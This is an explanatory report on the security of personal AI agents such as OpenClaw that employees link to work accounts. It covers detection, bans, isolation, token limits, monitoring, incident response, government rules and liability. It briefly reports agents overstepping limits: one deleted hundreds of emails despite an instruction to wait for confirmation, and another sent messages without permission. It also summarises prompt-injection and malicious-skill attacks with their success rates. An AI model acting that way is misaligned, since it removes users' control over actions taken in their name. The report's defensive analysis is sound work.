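CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes using endpoint records, the logs that security software keeps about programs on work computers, to find copies of OpenClaw and trace the system tools it runs. Microsoft's searches also cover cloud servers, agents that accept connections from other machines, and skills that only a few people have installed. A rare skill is worth checking because its name may imitate an approved skill's name.

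These records don't cover the engineer's home computer or a hosted agent such as Muse. Network logs can fill a small part of the gap. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* suggests looking for traffic to AI models from machines with no obvious reason to send it. It also suggests, half seriously, watching for a wave of requests to buy Mac minis, the small computers many enthusiasts run their agents on.

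An employer will learn of the remaining agents only if staff mention them. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers who used AI, across seven countries. Ninety percent of the executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used, but 52% of the workers had used an AI tool without approval, and 24% did so regularly. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 21.1% of organisations said they could not account for unsanctioned agent activity, and the share that could not tell whether staff used unsanctioned AI tools had nearly tripled in a year, to 17.6%.

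Okta also asked why people went around the rules. Eighty percent said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team already used the tool, and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. Only 6% didn't know they needed approval, so reminding people of the rules will probably change little.

An employer will get better answers if it promises not to punish anyone for answering honestly. It should also ask about actions, such as "Have you let any AI service open your work mail or calendar?", because someone who uses an assistant to book meetings may not think of it as an agent. If nobody in a department reports an agent but the grant list contains six, the questions have failed to find them.

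An AI account opened with a work email address may still be outside the employer's control. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a company Akamai recently bought that monitors AI use at its customers. About 47% of the AI conversations in that data went through personal accounts. Of those that used a work identity, 14.4% were on a personal subscription. In total, about 55% of the conversations were outside any licence the employer managed. The Vercel employee also used a work account for a consumer product, and an employer that treats every sign-up with a work address as approved would miss such use.

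### How many to expect

It is hard to judge whether a search has worked without some idea of how many agents there are. Suppose the water company has 4,000 staff, 10% of them run a personal agent, and 30% of those have linked it to a work account. That gives 4,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 120 people. All three inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal with the two percentages:

| Staff who run an agent | If 10% of them linked a work account | If 30% did | If 50% did |
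|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (40 people) | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 5% (200 people) | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 10% (400 people) | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| 20% (800 people) | 80 | 240 | 400 |

The best-known figure for the first percentage, 22%, is easy to misuse. In early 2026 Token Security (2026) found that 22% of its customer organisations had employees using OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. An organisation with one user among thousands of staff would count. Business of Tech (2026) reported the figure as about 22% of employees at those organisations. That version would give the water company 880 agents and, at 30%, 264 linked to work accounts, more than twice the original estimate.

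Akamai's measurements are more useful because they don't rely on what people say. At companies with more than 2,500 employees, 9.5% of users had an AI browser extension, and at medium-sized companies 17.7% did. An extension is easier to install than OpenClaw and often does much less, so 10% is probably too high an estimate for the share of users with agents they installed themselves. Hosted agents need no installation and could raise the number. Okta's finding that 68% of workers use AI agents doesn't help here because it includes products that employers buy, such as Microsoft Copilot.

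Two surveys suggest about 50% for the second percentage. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI risks rise* reports that 51% of 2,000 British and American employees had connected unapproved AI tools to work systems. *Barndoor.ai Finds That 50% of Knowledge Workers Are Giving Unsanctioned AI Access* reports that half the participants had given AI access to work applications, most often email and calendars. Both surveys cover AI tools in general, and companies with a commercial interest paid for them, so 50% is a reasonable upper end of the range.

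If 4 people have granted an agent access, someone in IT can talk to all of them in a day. Talking to 120 people would take weeks but is still possible, while 400 would call for a rule that the company's systems enforce automatically. The company should therefore focus on counting actual grants rather than refining the percentages.

Once an employer has two separate lists of people with linked agents, it can estimate the total, including people on neither list, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the grant review finds 40 people with linked agents, 30 people declare one on a form, and 10 people are on both lists. A quarter of the people on the grant list also declared an agent on the form. If a quarter of everyone with a linked agent did so, the total is 30 ÷ 0.25, or 120. The real total is probably higher, because someone who leaves an agent off the form may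 also have avoided leaving a grant.

The total also doesn't show how much access each person has. Three network administrators with linked agents may pose a greater risk than a hundred billing staff with them, so the company should look first at the people whose accounts can reach the most.

### A ban, isolation or an approved alternative

The case for a ban is that nobody can yet secure these agents well enough for work. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argued this soon after OpenClaw became popular. "The answer has to be 'no,'" he wrote in an article that longform.social reposted. Microsoft was slightly less strict in February, writing that most organisations may be right not to deploy OpenClaw.

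OpenClaw has improved since then, with more than a hundred updates by late April. But *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also counted more than 400 published flaws by then, over ten of them critical. It advises against using the open-source version in mission-critical environments. A water company can reasonably ban OpenClaw for anyone with access to the pump controls.

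Employees may keep using agents secretly after their employer bans them. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*). The security company BlackFog found that 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if their employer offered no approved option, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

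These surveys show that some employees link agents despite a ban, but neither compared companies with and without one, so they don't show that bans are ineffective. A ban that halves the number of linked agents may be worthwhile even if the other half are harder to find. The more serious drawback is probably that an engineer who has broken the rule has a reason to delay reporting a stolen token, and the thief can use it in the meantime.

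An employer can enforce part of a ban by requiring an administrator to approve any outside app that asks for broad access. This would probably have stopped the Vercel employee's grant, whatever the written policy was. Some staff will then look for another way to give their agent work mail, such as forwarding it to a private address. Signs of this include new forwarding rules and staff opening work mail in an unfamiliar browser.

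Isolation lets people experiment without giving the agent anything valuable. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* argues that OpenClaw can be run safely only in a disposable, closed-off environment with no access to sensitive data. Microsoft similarly recommends a virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts and data that exist only for the agent. But the planner wanted a summary of real conversations, which an isolated agent can't provide. Someone may eventually connect a real mailbox to the test machine to make the agent useful. The grant list would then show the test agent acting for a member of staff instead of for its own account.

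An employer can offer staff an approved alternative, an agent that it buys and manages. The employer chooses the connectors, and its contract with the provider can cover logs and suspension. Prompt injection remains a risk, but the employer can see much more of what happens. Okta argues that staff will use the secure option when it is also the easiest. Okta sells such an option, but its survey gives the claim some support, since convenience was the most common reason for going around the rules.

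Offering approved tools does not stop staff from using others. Hale (2026) reported in October, in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Of the unapproved-tool users Okta surveyed, 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. If few staff use the company's agent and the number of access grants to outside tools keeps growing, staff probably find the company's agent inadequate.

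These options work best together. In Muncaster's *Agentic Threats* (2026), Diana Kelley of Noma Security recommends classifying the agents an employer finds as approved, tolerated with limits, or denied, and offering an alternative with each denial. The water company could ban personal agents from every account that can reach operational systems, offer a managed agent for mail and meetings, and give enthusiasts an isolated machine.

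Whatever rule the company sets, employees must be able to find and understand it. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives thought their AI policy was very clear, but 57% of workers found theirs unclear, hard to find or missing. A rule like "Don't use unauthorised AI" doesn't make clear to an engineer whether a personal agent may access a calendar. A useful rule names the accounts and systems that no personal agent may access, and whom to ask about the rest.

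### Narrowing what an agent can reach

An agent with its own account can open only what someone has shared with that account. The engineer might share a calendar and one project folder but not the mailbox. Colleagues and anyone reading the logs can then tell the agent from the engineer, and the company can suspend the agent without locking the engineer out. IMDA also recommends using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one that can do everything, so that an intruder who takes over the scheduling agent does not gain control of the one that writes code.

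The agent's tokens should give it little access and expire soon. IMDA describes a way to keep real credentials out of the agent. The agent sends each request with a placeholder, and a program outside its control replaces this with the real credential before passing the request on. An infostealer that copied the agent's folder would get placeholders instead of the credentials. This method doesn't help much against prompt injection, because a misled agent can still send requests through the same program. The program can, however, refuse destinations that the agent has no reason to contact.

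Device-bound sign-in ties access to a particular computer, so it would probably have kept the hackers out of 3CX's VPN. It would not have helped Vercel, though. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that an approved app keeps its tokens on its own servers, so someone who steals them there does not need the employee's computer. Employers need both device checks for people and limits on the access granted to apps.

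Approval for risky actions works only if something other than the agent enforces it. Summer Yue's agent deleted hundreds of emails despite an instruction to wait for confirmation. IMDA warns that agents can forget or get round such instructions, and recommends building approval steps into the surrounding system. For example, a mail service could refuse a mass deletion until a person confirms it on a separate screen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the people who run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

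Wang and colleagues gave OpenClaw written safety principles, such as confirming before it acts on outside systems. Averaged over the three kinds of tampering, attacks on the agent succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 88% with no defence. Adding safety facts to its memory brought the average down to about 50%, and the security checklist brought it down to about 30%. All of these defences depended on the model following advice, and the programs inside malicious skills largely bypassed them.

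The study did not test separate accounts, narrow tokens or approval outside the agent. The case for those controls rests on how past intrusions worked, which is weaker evidence than a trial. An employer can partly make up for this by testing its own set-up. IMDA recommends asking the agent to open a file it should not be able to reach and checking that it fails. It also suggests asking the agent to clean up a folder, refusing permission when it asks, and seeing what it does next.

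The last control is to separate agents from sensitive systems. IMDA notes that a container alone may not be enough, because it shares parts of the operating system with everything else on the computer and an intruder may escape from it. The agent's machine also needs limits on what it can connect to. At the water company, neither an agent nor the laptop it runs on should have any route to the systems that control pumps and valves.

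| Control | Documented case it would probably have stopped or limited | How it can fail | How the failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator approval for broad grants | Vercel, 2026 | Staff find another way to share their mail | New forwarding rules to private addresses |
| A separate account for the agent | The OpenClaw agent that sent Discord messages without its user's permission | Someone shares everything with the agent's account | The agent can open as much as its owner |
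| Short-lived tokens kept outside the agent | The infostealer that copied an OpenClaw folder | A misled agent still makes requests | Requests to unfamiliar services |
| Device-bound sign-in | The login to 3CX's VPN | Managers allow exceptions that nobody removes | Logins from unmanaged machines |
| Approval enforced outside the agent | The deletion of Yue's emails | People approve without reading | Approval of nearly every request within seconds |
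| Separation from sensitive systems | The hackers' move to 3CX's build systems | Someone adds a temporary link between networks | A test connection from the office succeeds |

### Watching logins and agents

Many employers treat a login as low-risk if it comes from an ordinary broadband connection near the employee's home. Covert networks have made that unsafe, since a hacker may be connecting through a hijacked router nearby.

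The NCSC and its partners set out their April 2026 advice on remote connections in three levels. They advise all organisations to know which of their devices face the internet, record what normal VPN connections look like, use regularly updated lists of covert-network addresses, and require multifactor login.

Larger or more exposed organisations can go further by letting only listed addresses connect to the VPN and by comparing each connection's location, operating system and time zone with what they expect. They can also expose fewer systems to the internet and require machine certificates, which are digital credentials that prove which computer is connecting. The largest or most threatened organisations can search their logs for addresses that seem to belong to home routers or smart devices, and track each covert network as they would a hacking group.

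Some of these measures would help the water company more than others. Internet providers change the IP addresses of home connections, so a list of permitted addresses would regularly lock staff out unless everyone connected through a service with a fixed address. A rule based on location does little to stop a hacker using a hijacked router in the same county, and a hacker who knows which time zone the company expects can imitate it. A hijacked router can pass on traffic, but it doesn't have the certificate installed on the planner's machine. The NCSC does not rank the measures within each level, but certificates look like the best first purchase for this company.

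A certificate doesn't help if the hacker controls the certified laptop, because the login looks legitimate. The employer therefore also has to watch what happens after login. After the Russian router campaign, Microsoft recommended logging when someone searches a mailbox or opens its messages, and using its reports on risky sign-ins. It also advised requiring another proof of identity whenever Microsoft rates a sign-in as medium risk or higher. A thief who already has a session token may never face that check, because they don't need to sign in again. Microsoft therefore also recommends continuous access evaluation, which checks during a session whether access should continue.

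It makes more sense to compare an agent's activity with its own previous month than with a human's. Hanah-Marie Darley of Geordie AI told Muncaster that autonomous tools tend to make repeated requests, send automatic messages and work across several systems, which can look like the behaviour of a dishonest employee. If the company compares the engineer's agent with a human, it will get an alert every night, and someone will eventually switch the alerts off. An agent that has only ever read the calendar should cause concern if it starts downloading attachments.

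Changes to an agent's set-up can be a better sign of an intruder than its activity. Microsoft lists new OAuth approvals, new scheduled tasks, changed instructions and tools that have gained permanent approval as signs that an intruder is trying to keep control. The employer can check all of these every week on a managed pilot machine, but on the engineer's home computer it can see only the OAuth approvals.

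An agent's own logs are also easy to lose. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts, and IMDA recommends moving them to a permanent one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise preventing agents from writing to logs at all, since a hijacked agent could remove the evidence. Activity in Google's log during a gap in the agent's log would be a strong reason to investigate.

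An outsider may be the first to notice a breach. One customer says OpenAI warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel published its bulletin, though Trend Micro notes that this account rests on a single source. The water company should have an address for such warnings and someone to check it, including at weekends.

### Responding to stolen access

Resetting the router after a router campaign, or changing the password after a phishing email, is not enough. A stolen token can keep working after the router is clean, and an app can keep its access to a Google calendar after the password changes. People tend to start by repairing whatever they think the hacker broke into, but at Vercel, cleaning the employee's laptop would have achieved nothing, because the stolen token came from Context.ai.

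An employer also cannot rely on the agent's maker for a prompt warning. Context.ai knew about its break-in in March but did not conclude until April, partly from information Vercel gave it, that the hacker had probably taken users' tokens as well. If the maker of any connected agent reports a break-in, the employer should assume the tokens were stolen and cancel them.

For the engineer's agent, a sensible order would be:

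1. Revoke access at the employer's end. An administrator notes the name and permissions of each grant, then revokes it, ends the engineer's sessions, cancels the Slack token and removes the SSH key from the flow-meter server. This comes first because a thief may be using copies on another machine, and it does not depend on reaching the engineer.
2. Stop the agent and keep a copy of its files. The engineer disconnects the home computer from the internet, or asks the provider to suspend a hosted agent. The copy goes somewhere the company can examine it without running anything.
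3. Replace the other secrets the agent could read, such as passwords in emails or keys in project folders. The engineer does this from a clean computer.
4. Remove the skills by rebuilding the agent's machine or environment. Deleting a malicious skill does not remove other programs it may have installed.
5. Check the memory, instructions and scheduled tasks before any of them go back.
6. Reconnect only what the engineer needs, with narrower permissions than before.

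Reconnecting comes last because malware still on the computer would copy the new tokens. The engineer may be tempted to reconnect much earlier, because the agent will probably ask for the mailbox again after the revocation, and pressing "Allow" would undo the revocation. A new grant to the same app within hours shows that this has happened. Administrators can prevent it by blocking the app first.

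Revocation can also look complete when it isn't. An access token issued before the revocation may keep working until it expires, often about an hour later, unless the service checks it again, so the company should also check its logs the next day. Activity at that point from an app it thought it had removed suggests a second grant, another installation or a different kind of connection.

Microsoft recommends backing up OpenClaw's workspace so that the owner can rebuild the agent quickly. But Wang and colleagues point out that installing a skill puts its files in the workspace, so a recent backup may restore the malicious skill along with the useful notes. The company should use a backup from before the problem began, or start with an empty workspace and copy the notes across by hand. If the old behaviour returns after a clean installation, the company should check the restored files first.

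Reading all of the notes can fail too. If an attacker has split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces, as in a hypothetical case that IMDA describes, a reviewer who checks one line at a time would approve every piece. For an agent with access to work accounts, discarding the memory is usually safer than cleaning it, and the planner would lose only a few preferences about meetings. The company should keep a copy of the old memory, since it may show when the trouble started.

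The search then has to extend beyond the agent to whatever the intruder reached. IMDA notes that recovery may need to cover connected services and stored data as well as the machine. At the water company, this means checking the mailbox for forwarding rules, Slack for messages the engineer did not write, and the flow-meter server for new keys or accounts. Colleagues who received a file or link from the agent need a warning. If the same key could give access to systems closer to the pumps, the people who run the plant need to know at the start of the response.

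Investigating a breach can take much longer than revoking a grant. When Vercel (2026) widened its review, it found more compromised accounts, as well as some customer accounts that hackers seemed to have entered separately. It had to tell the two groups apart before it could advise the customers. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after first announcing it.

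## Judging what governments and agent makers have done

The water company can cancel the engineer's access grants, but it can't update the copy of OpenClaw on the engineer's home computer. The engineer can update it but can't know whether a foreign intelligence service is interested in the company's servers. The employee owns the computer and runs the agent, the employer owns the data, a third party writes the software, and only a government can do much about another government's hackers. Most of what governments and agent makers have done since early 2026 applies to one of these parties at a time and leaves it largely unclear who is responsible for a private agent that holds an employer's access.

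### China's restrictions

No other government appears to have gone as far as China, where OpenClaw became a craze. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* reports that nearly a thousand people queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it for free. In early February 2026 the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that badly configured copies could expose their owners to attack.

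The national emergency response centre, CNCERT, followed in March with a broader alert about weak default settings, malicious add-ons and prompt injection. The alert applied particularly to sensitive sectors such as finance and energy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on OpenClaw*, which dates it to 12 March. It was probably issued on 10 March, because *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reported on 11 March that it had come out the day before.

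Also on 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reprints the report. Several notices required anyone who already had the software to tell their superiors, so that someone could check it and possibly remove it.

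Press accounts disagree on whether China banned OpenClaw. Some notices forbade certain employees to install it, while others only asked them to get approval first. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* uses "bans" in its headline but "warned" in its first sentence. *AI bot hype in China*, from the German technology site heise online, concluded that China had avoided a ban. *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, said Chinese agencies had "reportedly" banned it.

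These accounts are not independent, because they rely largely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The most likely explanation is that different bodies issued instructions of different strictness and there was no single national ban.

Some of the notices covered employees' personal phones, but only those using the company's network, which the employer controls anyway. They apparently didn't cover a phone on a mobile connection, even one running an agent linked to work chat. One of Bloomberg's sources also said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. If so, China restricted the agents of people who don't work for the state, presumably because a relative's messages can reveal a soldier's whereabouts.

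Later Chinese documents came closer to addressing the problem of private agents with work access. Guidelines of 22 March advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, and to keep it off everyday work computers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). On 31 March the standards body TC260 published a draft guide that directly addressed "shadow agents", its term for unsanctioned agents. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) notes that the draft excluded commercial systems, so it would not have covered an agent like Muse.

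TC260 released a final guide on 1 July. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* says it supports individuals and organisations at every stage, from assessing an agent to removing it. Guides of this type recommend measures and carry no penalties of their own.

On 8 May, between the draft and the final guide, three Chinese government bodies issued a general policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. In sensitive sectors, regulators may require makers to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. Lower-risk uses, such as office work, rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. The planner's agent could therefore count as a low-risk office tool even though the conversations it reads belong to a utility. The policy also gives users the final decision over what an agent does. This protects the planner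 from the agent, but it doesn't protect the utility from the planner's decision to link the agent to its Slack.

No public data exist on how many state employees complied or whether the restrictions prevented any intrusion. The Online Citizen found that people were selling removal services for about 299 yuan ($44), so some owners did give up the software. Removing it does not cancel the access its owner had granted, though, and letting a stranger do the work adds a risk. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for developers of OpenClaw apps. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that adoption was still outpacing the regulators.

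### Rules and advice elsewhere

Singapore has given the most specific advice to private users. CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity agency, has separate lists for individuals and organisations. The list for individuals tells them not to install the open-source version on devices that hold sensitive data, to run it from an account with few privileges, and to replace its tokens regularly. These measures would help the engineer, but the list mentions protecting passwords, financial records and personal information without mentioning an employer's accounts. IMDA comes closer to covering those accounts by warning against installing OpenClaw on a primary work device or a personal one that contains sensitive data.

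Other advice is for organisations. Britain's NCSC recommends "starting with tightly bounded pilots", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. This advice and the joint guidance that six agencies published in May help employers that are deploying an agent, but not employers whose staff have already deployed one. In March, Western Australia's government told administrators to update OpenClaw and said it had no reports of attackers exploiting the flaws on its networks, according to WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, since a government's network monitoring does not cover its employees' home computers.

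Two governments took stronger measures in October 2026, but against particular companies' products. Sweden's government blocked ChatGPT and Claude over concern that sensitive information could end up in unregulated AI platforms (Collins, 2026, *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns*). In the United States, a Homeland Security order barred civilian agencies from buying or using products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Stan (2026), in *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*, says the reason was the risk that sensitive data could reach Beijing.

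Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the DeepSeek order does not cover private computers or personal use, and that other companies' products built on DeepSeek will be hard to track. A federal employee could run a DeepSeek model behind an agent at home and link the agent to a work calendar without breaking this order, although the agency's other rules would probably forbid it. Both measures also deal with what staff give to an AI company, whereas the water company worries that hackers will take over an agent, whichever company made the model.

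As of early December 2026, the Chinese notices appear to be the only official rules, rather than advice, that restrict personal agents on employees' own devices.

### Laws on routers and other devices

Court-approved operations against router networks clean up after an intrusion. Product law can require makers to prevent some weaknesses before sale. The table lists the three main measures and what each covers.

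| Measure | Dates | What it requires | Home routers | OpenClaw on a laptop | Hosted agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US restriction on foreign-made consumer routers | March 2026 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves no new models without a government exception | New models only | No | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings, security updates, and reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting | Yes | Partly, depending on who supplies it | Probably, where the service supports an app sold in the EU |
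| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a stated period of security updates | Yes | No | No |

The American restriction does little about the routers that state actors have used so far. Most of the routers in the KV botnet were old, unsupported models, which owners are still allowed to use. The British rules require manufacturers to say how long they will provide updates but set no minimum. The EU normally requires at least five years of support, which addresses the lack of updates more directly, though many households keep a router for longer.

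The EU law matters most for agents because it covers software sold separately from a device. The British regime excludes ordinary laptops and desktop computers, and programs that owners later install on them. But the EU law treats free software differently if nobody supplies it commercially. OpenClaw's foundation may count as an "open-source software steward", a category for organisations that support free software. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but do not face fines. A company that sold its own version of OpenClaw in the EU would have a manufacturer's full duties.

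None of these laws limits what access a user may give an agent. An agent could have secure settings and timely updates and still hold an access token for a work mailbox because the user pressed "Allow".

### What OpenClaw's maintainers have changed

OpenClaw's documented default settings are now much stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, the agent sends unknown senders on most chat channels a pairing code instead of acting on their messages, and the owner must list the groups the agent may answer. A built-in check shows owners whether their settings have become less safe.

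There are exceptions. Versions packaged as containers accept connections from the network by default, and a few workplace chat services trust every member of the workspace. An agent that can send messages may also, by default, send them across conversations and from one chat service to another. The planner's agent at the water company could therefore copy something from the work Slack to a private WhatsApp chat without anyone changing a setting. Confining messages to one service by default would reduce this risk, but it would also remove some of the convenience people want from the agent.

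In May 2026 IMDA still described the default settings as permissive, and a Chinese alert in March described copies that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. The documentation may describe a newer version than either source covered, and containers and rented servers may also explain part of the difference. An employer should therefore check the actual installation rather than rely on any of these descriptions.

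Credential handling changed less than the announcements suggest. At the end of February, OpenClaw (2026) released a way to store secrets outside its settings, but the method is optional and does not cover refresh tokens, such as the one for the engineer's mailbox.

ClawHub now scans each new skill automatically. It approves those that look harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. When OpenClaw announced the scans, it acknowledged that they would not catch everything, and gave the example of a skill that uses ordinary language to tell an agent to do something harmful.

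The scanner misses some malicious skills and flags some harmless ones. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that had passed the checks by May. OpenClaw's maintainers reported closing more than 700 moderation issues in about a month, and some 460 of these were appeals by authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. If warnings are often wrong, users will learn to ignore them. In May OpenClaw described a system that lets ClawHub label each release of an add-on and refuse downloads of bad ones. The maintainers still let users install add-ons from other sites or from a file someone sends them, on the grounds that people own their own machines. That is a reasonable position for a free program, but it means the marketplace can't protect an employer from add-ons that an engineer gets elsewhere and installs at home.

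The maintainers have also changed how they publish the program itself. Steinberger used to make releases alone. Now a second employee of the foundation takes part, and someone approves each release. This should make it harder for an intruder with one stolen account to do what hackers did to Mastra.

OpenClaw is unusually open about the security reports it receives. By 30 April, its GitHub page showed 1,309 received since 10 January. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 that reporters had called critical, they published 14 and rejected 95 (87%). Many of the rejected reports described the agent doing what its owner had set it up to do. The raw count of reports therefore exaggerates the danger, but 14 critical flaws in under four months is still a lot for a program that reads people's mail.

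OpenClaw's maintainers also wrote that new reports of flaws had fallen significantly as they improved security. That could be because there were fewer flaws to find or because researchers had moved on to other software. The number of copies exposed to the internet had probably fallen by the end of March, which is better evidence that owners are safer, but hardly any of those copies ran on home computers.

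Most of the security work was for organisations where several people share an agent. The maintainers say that most ordinary users never face those threats, and that they accepted the loss of some features for people running OpenClaw on a single machine. They designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, and cited this in response to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had switched off protections and given the agents administrator rights, so the results don't show what happens with default settings. But having one trusted owner doesn't solve prompt injection, since anyone can email that owner.

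Tencent has contributed full-time maintainers to OpenClaw, and its internal security team has a direct line for exchanging information about flaws. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them. If that duty applies to what Tencent learns this way, the ministry could hear of some flaws before users have a fix. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the risk is small when the maintainers publish a fix quickly. An employer with reason to worry about Chinese hackers should still make sure that any copy it allows is updated promptly.

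### What the large providers can do

Companies that host agents can update every user's copy at once, suspend an account and cancel its tokens without the owner's help. Anthropic did something similar when it signed out stolen Claude sessions in the summer. This control would have helped OpenClaw owners who never installed the January fix.

Hosting also puts many people's tokens in one place, as it did at Context.ai. Outsiders can scan the internet for OpenClaw, but they can't inspect Muse or dots in the same way. They have to rely on what Meta and OpenAI publish to judge whether these are safer. Neither company appears to have published how many users' agents intruders have taken over. Muse's read-only option for email is a useful limit, but only if the employee chooses it.

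### Who should be liable

If state hackers use the engineer's agent to reach the flow-meter server, they will not pay for the damage. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, name others who might be responsible when an agent does harm: its developer, the platform that hosts it, the organisation that deployed it, and the person it was acting for. They expect that placing full responsibility on deployers would make adoption slow and uneven, and that placing it on platforms could lead platforms to severely restrict what agents may do. If nobody knows who is responsible, organisations may hold back from using agents and victims may get no compensation.

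Here the deployer is the engineer, who could not pay for the losses from an interruption to a region's water supply. That inability to pay is the best argument for holding the maker liable. A maker can change a bad default for every user at once, but has little financial reason to do so when the loss falls on an employer that never bought the product.

The argument against liability is partly about control. Tang and Saadé note that liability traditionally depends on whether someone could foresee the harm, authorised the action and controlled what happened. The engineer authorised the connection, a stranger wrote the planted text, and another company supplied the model that followed it. Liability for free software could also drive away volunteers, while altered copies continued to circulate with nobody responsible for them. Microsoft, which sells agents, helped fund the paper, but its point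 about control is still sound.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Only individuals, not employers, can claim under it, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes or free software supplied outside a commercial activity. The engineer might have a claim over lost family photographs, but the water company would have to rely on contracts or ordinary negligence law.

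Insurance may not cover the losses either. Tang and Saadé warn that uncertainty over who carried out an attack can affect whether an insurer invokes a war exclusion, which denies cover for acts of war. Firm attribution to a government could therefore make it harder for an employer to recover its losses. Employers should ask their insurers about this before an incident.

Holding makers liable makes most sense when they were clearly in control, as when a provider loses tokens stored on its own servers. It is harder to justify when someone deceives an agent that its owner installed and configured, at least until courts or regulators decide what a careful maker should have done.

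### Minimum security requirements

A legal minimum for default settings would help to settle that. Most people never change their settings, and the British ban on shared default passwords shows that a government can write a simple rule and easily check whether it is followed. A similar rule for agents might require connections to start as read-only and access to expire unless the owner renews it.

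Mahmood (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, argues that security standards would speed up the use of agents, because American agencies are delaying it over security concerns. He proposes that the Pentagon make security standards a condition of its contracts, and that Congress set minimum standards for all large AI developers. These proposals mainly address the danger that someone tampers with a model during training. They would not cover OpenClaw, whose makers don't train a model, and a condition on government purchases doesn't affect an agent that an employee pays for privately.

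Fixed minimum protections seem worthwhile for commercial agents, provided they are few and easy to test. The main objection is that agents change quickly, so a detailed rule could soon be out of date. Owners can also turn protections off, and they have a reason to if the agent keeps asking for permission. The minimums would make careless connections to work accounts less common, but they wouldn't stop an employee who deliberately links a work mailbox.

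### Limits on employees' own devices

The 3CX breach is the strongest case for restricting private devices, because a work login should never have been on an employee's own computer. The case against is that an employer can't enforce such a rule without inspecting private property, which would expose family messages and medical records. Staff may also hide their agents, as they may under a ban, and a rule about devices doesn't cover agents that run on a provider's servers.

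American law already has a more limited model. In 2023 the government barred TikTok from phones used for federal contract work, including phones that contractors' employees own, but not from phones they use only privately. A similar rule for agents could forbid people with access to pumps or other critical controls from connecting any personal agent to the accounts they use for that work, wherever the agent runs. Employers could enforce much of this rule by blocking those connections, without inspecting anyone's home computer.
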